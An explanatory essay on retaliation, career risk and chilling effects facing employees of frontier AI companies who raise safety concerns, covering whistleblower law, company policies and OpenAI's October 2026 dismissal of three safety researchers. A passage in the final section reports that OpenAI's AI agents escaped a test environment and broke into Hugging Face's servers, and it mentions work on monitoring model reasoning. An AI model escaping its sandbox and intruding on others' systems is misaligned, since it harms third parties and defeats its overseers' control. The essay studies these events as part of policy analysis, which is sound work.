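# Retaliation, career risk and chilling effects on AI employees who speak out

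## Retaliation, blacklisting and chilling effects: the terms and the setting

Employees at the companies building the most capable AI systems sometimes learn of a danger, or of misconduct, before anyone outside does. They then have to decide whether to say anything, whom to tell, and what they are likely to lose by it. They could lose a job, a large holding of company shares, or their reputation among people who hire for similar work elsewhere. Their decisions matter to outsiders, who have few other ways to find out how a model behaved in testing or why a company released it anyway. People disagree about how much these employees risk, partly because they use one word for several different things.

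### The terms

Frontier AI companies are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, that build the most capable general AI models. Speaking out means criticizing one's employer or warning of a danger, whether privately to a manager or publicly in a newspaper interview.

Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for speaking out. A company that fires an engineer for telling the state attorney general about a failed safety test has retaliated. The employer's reason can be hard to establish, because companies also dismiss outspoken people for leaking, poor work or misconduct, and the order of events rarely shows which reason applied. That is why people still argue over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

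Subtle retaliation stops short of dismissal. A manager might leave a critic out of launch reviews, give her computing budget to another team, or pass her over for promotion, and could offer an innocent explanation for each step. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes one AI employee who expected that using official reporting channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

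Blacklisting is when several employers refuse to hire a person because of past criticism. They may have an agreement, or they may just talk to each other. For example, a recruiter might drop a candidate after a friend at the candidate's old firm calls him a troublemaker, and two other firms might hear the same story and drop him too. With nothing in writing, the candidate learns only that other people got the jobs. This makes blacklisting hard to prove or rule out, and the closest thing to a test is to check whether past critics were hired elsewhere.

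Self-censorship means withholding something one believes and would otherwise say, for fear of the consequences. A researcher censors herself if she cuts a paragraph about a weak safety test from an internal memo because she thinks it will hurt her at the next promotion round. A colleague who cuts the same paragraph because the details would help an attacker is not self-censoring, although a reader could not tell the two memos apart.

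A chilling effect is the self-censorship that a rule, a threat or an example of punishment causes in people whom nobody has punished. If a company fires one engineer and her teammates stop posting in the internal safety channel, their silence is the chilling effect. The firing need not have been retaliation. A dismissal for genuine misconduct can chill a team just as well, provided the team thinks the official reason is a pretext. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, make a related point: almost no one can prove that a given firing was retaliation, and colleagues draw their own conclusions from that. (Ganz and Koch also worked on the Wilson paper, and both pieces argue for new legislation.)

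One rough gauge of fear is the anonymous share of an open letter, the fraction of its verified signatories who withhold their names.

### Four audiences for a concern

Wilson and colleagues sort disclosures by whether the recipient is the employer, a government body, or the public, which includes everyone else. Under their scheme, outside evaluators belong to the public. For AI companies, it makes more sense to treat evaluators separately, because they are somewhere between insiders and strangers.

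Employees usually raise a concern with their manager first. This breaks no confidence, and the company can fix the problem without embarrassment. But the employer then knows who complained, and the manager may have made the decision the employee is complaining about.

An outside evaluator is an organization independent of an AI company, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests the company's models or investigates its incidents. Evaluators understand the technical detail and usually work under their own confidentiality agreements. In November 2026 OpenAI named four evaluators as embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include one for discussions with employees. An employee who talks to an assessor under such an arrangement has the company's permission. Without that permission, the same conversation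 could breach her confidentiality agreement, however careful the evaluator is.

Regulators, which here include attorneys general and other public authorities, can investigate and sometimes punish. The law also gives employees more room to disclose secrets to them than to any other audience. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the legal think tank LawAI, points out that this immunity applies only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It therefore doesn't cover an employee who reveals a trade secret to warn about something dangerous but lawful.

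Employees can also go to the public through the press, social media or an open letter. Publicity can bring pressure when every other route has failed, but it exposes the speaker most, because trade secret law gives no comparable immunity for telling a journalist. There is a real argument for this limit. As LawAI notes, a law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let rivals obtain secrets by hiring the people who knew them, and might give dangerous technical details to people who would misuse them.

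### A small labor market

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Figures for the other firms are less certain. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ several thousand people each. Meta is a much bigger company, but its AI division had just under 3,000 people in October 2025, after job cuts. xAI probably has the smallest staff of the five. Together, the five firms' AI workforce is roughly in the low tens of thousands, and many of these people sell or support products and would never see a worrying test result.

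An unsigned complaint is not very anonymous in a group of 20 or 50 specialists who all know who ran which test. Public counts of such groups are scarce and old. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that about 16 people there still worked on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, down from about 30. The companies have grown a great deal since then, and presumably their safety teams have too.

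Staff also move among the same few firms. Only these companies have the computing power and unreleased models that much frontier research requires, so a specialist who wants to keep doing this work has perhaps five serious employers to choose from. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research arm, lists among them OpenAI's former vice president of research and its former vice president of safety and policy. In a field this small, an interviewer may well know a candidate's last manager, which makes informal blacklisting easy. The small field could also work in a critic's favor, since a rival that competes on its reputation for safety might be glad to hire someone who left over safety.

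High pay gives employees more to lose by leaving the field altogether. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards. This average measures the company's cost rather than take-home pay, and it can hide very large differences between people. Still, universities and charities pay far less.

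Non-disparagement terms, promises not to criticize the company, can deter speech even about facts already public. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign one or lose shares they had already earned, but it dropped the practice after the press reported it. Unsold shares can also deter speech without any such promise, because shareholders in a private company often need its consent to sell and bad publicity could lower the price. Anthropic's shares had no public market before its planned stock offering, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

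### Legal protection in late 2026

To win a retaliation case, an employee generally has to prove that she made a legally protected disclosure, that her employer then harmed her, and that the disclosure contributed to the harm. California's rule on causation is fairly favorable to employees. Once the employee shows that her disclosure was a contributing factor, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. AI employees have the most trouble with the first requirement, showing that the law protects their disclosure.

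California's basic whistleblower statute is section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. LawAI regards it as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies, because most people who work on frontier models live in the state. It covers any employee who reports a violation of any law or regulation, internally or to a government agency, but not one who reports a danger when nobody has broken a law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that users can get it to give effective help with a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports it.

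SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and fills part of this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

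SB 53 does not protect contractors, although the draft that LawAI analyzed had included them. Nor does it protect an engineer, salesperson or policy adviser who discovers a problem outside her own job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and for weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The law also sets a high threshold for harm. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it must arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control. Expert help with conventional explosives, another of LawAI's examples, would still not qualify.

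"Illusion" seems too strong to me for the whole arrangement, though, because the two California statutes work together. SB 53 created new duties, including publishing a safety framework and not misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and breaching them violates state law. An engineer outside the safety team who reports such a breach to the attorney general should therefore have a claim under section 1102.5.

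In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and once a whistleblower shows that they were harmed after making a report, the employer has to justify its actions. It protects reports of breaches of the Act rather than of danger as such, but the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many serious safety failures would also be breaches. The directive is limited more by geography, since most frontier staff work in California and Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. Britain has its own statute, which does protect reports of danger to health or safety.

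The audience matters under each of these laws:

| Who hears the concern | California section 1102.5 | California SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Yes, for violations of law | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act |
| Outside evaluators | No | No | Only on the terms for public disclosure |
| Regulators | Yes, for violations of law | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act |
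| Press and public | No | No | Mainly when official reports fail or danger is imminent |

US federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry, with statutes for aviation, railroads and food safety but none for AI. Employees have tried to use securities law instead, arguing that a company misleads investors when it breaks its public safety promises. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument fails if the company made no such promises. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission now puts less emphasis on enforcing its rule against using confidentiality agreements or other means to impede reports to the agency.

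Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S.1792, in the US Congress on 15 May 2025. A House version followed the same day, according to the American Institute of Physics page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill's main advance is that it would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health and safety, even if the employee can't point to a broken law, and with no 50-casualty threshold. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

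PolicySoup's legislative tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists the bill as still in committee, where the Senate sent it on the day it was introduced. In the view of Sayidali and colleagues, its best chance of a vote was a nearly identical amendment that Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered to the annual defense bill in June. That autumn, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two broader AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers. Any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

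Federal action could also remove protection. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state AI laws, including SB 53 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise that language.

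## Three views of what it costs to speak out

People disagree about what an AI employee risks by speaking out, even when they have watched the same resignations, dismissals and open letters. Some think the consequences are severe enough to keep most people silent. Others think they are mild, or at least becoming milder, because these employees are so hard to replace. The companies mostly argue that they enforce confidentiality without restricting opinions. A person can consistently hold more than one of these views, believing, for example, that a company had good grounds for firing someone and that the firing frightened everyone who worked nearby.

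### The case that the cost is heavy

The best-known statement of this view is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published in June 2024 by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold these companies to account while governments barely oversee them. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some of the signatories said they "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

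Since then OpenAI has dropped its non-disparagement terms, and California has given safety staff some protection for reporting dangers that break no law. People who think employees face serious consequences for speaking out don't find this very reassuring, partly because so few employers could hire a critic afterwards. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a "single, tightly connected ecosystem", in which rival companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

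Penalties are also hard to prove. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, advises them to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious, even inside the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives several reasons. A company's promise not to retaliate usually creates no enforceable right, because standard American employment terms let employers dismiss people at will. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law on financial whistleblowing, don't cover people who report only internally and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

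AIWI also says that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most whistleblowers report internally first (about three-quarters of those who won SEC awards did). Internal reporters would therefore make up most of the cases even if reporting internally were no more dangerous than reporting externally. AIWI's legal points seem stronger to me.

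The last part of the case is that one visible punishment silences many onlookers. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they wrote a letter to its safety oversight bodies titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said the way OpenAI handled and communicated the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at the company "is left guessing where the line is".

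If staff knew exactly what the company forbade, a dismissal would deter only people who planned to do that thing. When they don't know, it also deters cautious people from having conversations that the company would have allowed. A researcher with permission to discuss a test with an outside evaluator might start clearing every message with a lawyer, or just write fewer messages.

Readers can't tell from the letter how many people at OpenAI went quiet. The people who wrote it had been fired and had an interest in how others saw the dismissals. But they also asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which is a reasonable request whoever is right about the firings. Clear rules would leave employees guessing less about what is allowed, and OpenAI could write them without admitting to anything.

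A chilling effect can occur without anyone being fired. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 2024 signatories, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

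In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an op-ed written with Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, Koch (2026) connects employees' fear to the wider question of oversight. Koch is one of AIWI's two leaders. The three note that OpenAI signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days later fired three people, reportedly for sharing information with evaluators. They argue that under a voluntary system, a company shares only what it wants to. If they are right, employees' fear of speaking out removes one of the few remaining checks on what the company leaves out.

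One difficulty for this view is that people who say they cannot speak give outsiders little to assess. The newsletter Platformer, responding to the 2024 letter in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, complained that the allegations were thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer allowed that the signatories' confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. It could also mean that they had little to report.

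### The case that the cost is low or falling

Fewer people openly hold this view, and the best case for it comes from reporting on how much power top researchers have. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who openly criticize their employers' strategy and often get results. The companies need them to build better models, and very few people can do the work. In 2025, competition for staff pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, which Curi says gave them "enormous leverage over their employers". They also have favorable terms for earning their shares and loose rules about what they may post online.

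Curi gives some examples of this leverage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting it in several states. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. But a source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and someone with no sympathy for the researchers has little reason to exaggerate their influence.

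On this view, a critic who loses a job soon finds another. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and joined its rival Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). Even dismissal for alleged misconduct need not end a career. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hired a researcher whom the startup Thinking Machines had just dismissed, reportedly for "unethical conduct". However, he had not criticized anyone's safety practices, and OpenAI said it had been arranging the hire for weeks.

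Public reactions can also reward a critic. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with them (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Two people who still worked at Anthropic also agreed publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger probably didn't expect to lose his job for saying this.

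However, Hubinger and Leike are not typical. A company that would struggle to replace its head of alignment science could fairly easily replace a second-year engineer or a policy analyst, who also has no public following for protection. Curi's account is about an elite, and it also notes that OpenAI had just shown the limits of its tolerance by firing the three safety researchers.

High pay reflects the leverage that protects researchers, but it is also what they stand to lose. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that Coxon gave up shares to leave, so resigning on principle can be expensive even when the public applauds.

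The leverage may not last, either. Some researchers told Axios they see a narrowing window in which their skills command a premium, because AI systems may take over more of the work of improving AI. If so, the career risk of speaking out could fall for a few years and then rise.

### The case that companies are enforcing confidentiality

When OpenAI published a revised policy on raising concerns in January 2026, it wrote that it continues to "distinguish between raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets", and gave national security as a reason (OpenAI, 2026). Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

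OpenAI defended the October dismissals in the same terms. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026), the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers dispute this.

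Whatever happened in that case, the general argument is serious. Someone who sends a document outside the company puts it beyond the company's control, whether they meant to warn about a danger or impress a friend at a rival. A company can't easily make its rule depend on motive, because anyone it catches can claim a good one. The secrets can also be dangerous in themselves or worth a great deal to competitors. Companies take this seriously. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates.

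The critics accept much of the case for confidentiality. The 2024 signatories asked for a culture of open criticism "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". They agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once employees have an adequate way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, they should try that first. They disagreed with the companies about what happens when such a process fails. They wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who then went public with confidential information about a risk, and OpenAI has not made that promise.

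Leaks may also harm others who want to raise concerns. OpenAI's statement about the dismissals said that its work requires "a high degree of trust", but didn't elaborate much. One possible explanation is that executives who expect a memo to reach a reporter will send it to fewer people, and a safety researcher who no longer sees the launch plan can't object to it. In 2019, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the weekly all-staff meeting to once a month and complained that people kept leaking what was said there. It is unclear how often AI companies restrict information in response to leaks. If they do so often, protecting every leak could mean that staff learn of fewer problems they could speak out about.

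The company decides what counts as confidential, and nearly all the evidence for a serious warning will qualify. An employee may be free to believe that a model is unsafe but unable to show an outsider why. A company can also enforce a real rule selectively. Suppose ten employees send slightly too much detail to an evaluator, and the company dismisses only the one who had criticized a launch. That dismissal is retaliation even though the employee did break the rule. To recognize it, outsiders would need to know how the company treated the other nine, and companies seldom publish that.

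The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. That concern hardly applies to a company's procedures for handling complaints, yet the article also reports that one company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when the group campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

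### What the companies promise in writing

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors and interns as well as employees. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Under the policy, retaliation includes demotion, reduced responsibilities and subtler treatment such as "a pattern of intentionally isolating you", but not "honest feedback or performance management".

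A manager who sidelines a critic can call it performance management, so this exception covers the retaliation that is hardest to detect. But a company could hardly do without such an exception, because a poor performer could otherwise prevent her own dismissal by filing a complaint every few months.

What OpenAI protects depends on the audience. Employees may go to a manager, to the compliance team, or to an anonymous reporting line. They may also go to an outside authority, such as Congress or the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. Neither journalists nor outside evaluators appear among these authorities, and the company lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Under these rules, a researcher who tells the attorney general about a dangerous test result has used a right. If she tells an analyst at METR without permission,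 she has probably committed misconduct. (An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances.)

OpenAI also handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. It acknowledges a misconduct report within two business days, gathers the facts, and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

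When an employee raises a safety concern, the compliance team, with help from experts, checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but the concern does not start a formal investigation. This process would catch a launch that went ahead because an executive never saw the test results, but it offers less to an employee who thinks the right people saw everything and decided badly.

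AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, and judged that it at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. AIWI still questioned whether employees could enforce the promises and how independent the compliance team is, and noted that the policy includes no appeal process or regular reporting on how well the system works. This preliminary assessment covered the policy document and doesn't show how OpenAI treats people who use the policy. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Transformer wondered how much of OpenAI's earlier policy was public relations, given that the company published it after a damaging row over its exit agreements.

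Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do. AIWI notes that Anthropic explicitly does not present it as a complete whistleblowing policy, and that other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover violations of law and other misconduct. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable by January 2026.

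### A hypothetical example: belief and expected cost

Take an imaginary safety researcher who earns $1 million a year in salary and bonus. She thinks that her employer is about to release a model without an adequate test, and she is deciding whether to tell the board's safety committee. If the company dismissed her for it, she would lose the following:

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay during nine months without work | $0.75 million |
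| Lower pay in later jobs | $0.9 million |
| Unvested shares, which she forfeits if she leaves | $2 million |
| Total | $3.65 million |

The expected cost of speaking is this total multiplied by the chance of dismissal. If she believes the chance is 5%, the expected cost is $182,500. At 20%, it is $730,000. If she is willing to give up at most $400,000 to give the warning, she will speak only if she puts the chance below about 11%.

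An employee's decision depends on how likely she thinks she is to be dismissed for speaking out. The actual likelihood affects her decision only by shaping that belief. A company might dismiss only one critic in 50 and still have a safety team that stays silent because its members think the figure is one in five.

One visible firing can sharply raise an employee's estimate of the risk of speaking out. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her employer is tolerant and dismisses 2% of the people who speak out, and a 10% chance that it is harsh and dismisses 30%. She then estimates her own risk of dismissal at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. Then a colleague speaks out and loses his job. That outcome is 15 times as likely at a harsh company as at a tolerant one, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the chance that hers is harsh rises from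 10% to 62.5%. Her estimate of her own risk rises to 19.5%, about four times what it was, although the company's behavior toward critics may not have changed.

This calculation assumes she thinks her colleague lost his job for speaking out. If the company convinced her that he had sold code to a competitor, her estimate would barely change. A brief statement that someone broke the rules is unlikely to convince her, but privacy concerns and the risk of lawsuits often keep companies from saying more.

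The calculation also assumes that she doesn't hear about anyone who spoke out safely. If she knew of ten people who had raised concerns and kept their jobs, her estimate would fall to about 3.5%, below where it began. But complaints that lead to no punishment rarely become news, so employees probably overestimate the risk where punishment is rare. Companies could correct this fairly easily by publishing how many people raised concerns and what happened to them. If the figures showed that punishment was common, publishing them would make employees think the risk was higher.

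People holding the three views would put different numbers into the example. Someone who thinks the cost is low might expect a rival to hire her within a month at the same pay and replace half of her shares. Her total loss would be about $1.08 million, so a 5% chance of dismissal would have an expected cost of about $54,000. A company might reply that only leaking is risky, and that telling the board's committee carries almost no risk. Someone who thinks the cost is heavy would add smaller penalties than dismissal, which may be more likely. A 30% chance of missing a promotion worth $500,000 adds $150,000 to the expected cost, nearly as much as the example's 5% chance of being fired.

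Expected cost is also a simplification. Many people would pay well over $182,500 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $3.65 million, particularly if they had a mortgage or needed the job to stay in the country. The example leaves out severance pay and anything she might win in court, which would reduce her loss.

### The factual questions on which the views part

- **Why were people dismissed?** If companies are only enforcing confidentiality, they should be able to point to a rule that existed at the time, and they should treat people who break it for other reasons just as harshly. Evidence that they tolerated the same conduct from people who hadn't criticized them would count heavily the other way.
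- **What happens to critics who keep their jobs?** Few dismissals would mean little if managers routinely took away critics' projects or left them out of meetings.
- **Who gets hired again?** Famous scientists are the easiest cases for the low-cost view. It needs evidence about junior staff and people outside research too, including how long they were out of work and whether they could return to a frontier AI company.
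- **How many people stay silent, and about what?** Silence alone is poor evidence of fear, since some employees have no concerns to raise.
- **Is the cost changing?** New laws, published policies and public support might have lowered it since 2024, while the October 2026 dismissals might have raised what employees believe it to be. The actual and the believed cost could have moved in opposite directions.

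## Dismissed for speaking or for misconduct: OpenAI and xAI

Outsiders can't see a company's reasons for dismissing someone, and there may be more than one. Disputes about secrecy are especially hard to judge because the same act can be both a leak and a warning to an outsider about a danger. Courts infer the reasons from indirect evidence. Journalists and colleagues can do the same, though they usually have much less evidence.

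### How to infer the reason for a dismissal

People tend to notice timing first. A dismissal two days after a complaint looks worse than one two years after. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected complaints, though the employer can rebut the presumption. But timing is weak evidence when an employee complains often, because if a researcher raises a concern every month, any dismissal will come within a month of one.

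A more informative test is how the company treated colleagues who did the same thing but hadn't criticized it. This comparison should include whom the company chose to investigate. Suppose eight in ten people on a chaotic project broke some rule about handling information. An investigator who looked closely at three project members at random would find that all three had broken a rule about half the time (0.8³ is 51%). The breaches would be real, but they wouldn't explain why the company investigated those three people.

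Courts are also suspicious when an employer's explanation changes. If an employer says in March that it fired someone for poor performance, then says in June that the reason was a leak, it may have been looking for an excuse. Adding detail to the same explanation is less suspicious, since companies often say little at first and more when a dispute becomes public.

The clarity of the rule matters too. If the company had already written down that nobody may send test results outside the company, it can more plausibly say that it was enforcing the rule. A vague rule gives managers room to punish people they dislike, but it also makes honest mistakes more likely, so vagueness alone does not show that the company acted in bad faith.

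An employee can disprove the charge against her without proving retaliation. If a company fires her because it honestly but wrongly believes she leaked a document, and her complaints played no part in the decision, the firing is unfair but not retaliatory.

Laws differ on how much the disclosure must have mattered. The stricter standard, "but-for" causation, requires that the employer would not have dismissed the employee if she had kept quiet. Federal courts use this standard for retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. California's whistleblower statute first requires only that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal.

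Suppose an engineer complains to the board about a safety test, and in the same month emails a restricted file to her home account. The company dismisses her. If it normally gives a written warning for emailing restricted files home, her complaint was probably a but-for cause. If it dismisses everyone who does this, but an executive wrote that he was glad to be rid of a complainer, her complaint may have contributed without changing the outcome.

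When the evidence is mixed, the choice of standard can decide the case. Suppose a judge is convinced that an employee's complaint played some part in her dismissal, but thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She would lose under the but-for standard but win in California, where the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and 60% falls short of that.

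In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, need to show only that their disclosure contributed to the employer's decision to act against them, not that the employer intended to retaliate.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August.

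Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, also worked on the investigation. Both studied monitorability, or how well people can spot bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to preserving monitorability. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it that July.

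On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. OpenAI said the same day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The next day, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) cited reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

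The three answered on 8 October with a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and with separate posts on X. They described different exit conversations:

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by that person's account | Reply | Records that would test the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood | His messages to METR, and the written terms of METR's investigation |
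| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent | The original and edited documents, and his messages to managers and board members |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | Her requests to the IT department, and the mailbox's access logs |

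Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he added that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave him no details of what he had said or when. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns.

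Wang's account concerns a single email. Korbak and colleagues explained in the letter that her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own and didn't show who each message was for. She opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

The letter's writers also denied a rumor that they were the source for an article in The Information about supposedly less monitorable designs in OpenAI's newest models, and said the article had undermined their own work. They had also heard an allegation about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them.

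OpenAI rejected their account. It gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' work and told staff that OpenAI does "not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader also wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and preserving monitorability. NPR reported that OpenAI had sent the memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers posted.

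An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the three fired safety researchers had shown a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the coverage, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once. The company then posted a public statement on X on 9 October (CBS News).

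### Applying the tests to the October dismissals

A company could have acted at the end of September either to punish critics or because it had finished an investigation. All three had posted on X that month, either calling for companies to slow down or highlighting safety concerns. But the alleged misconduct, at least where METR was involved, probably also dates from that summer.

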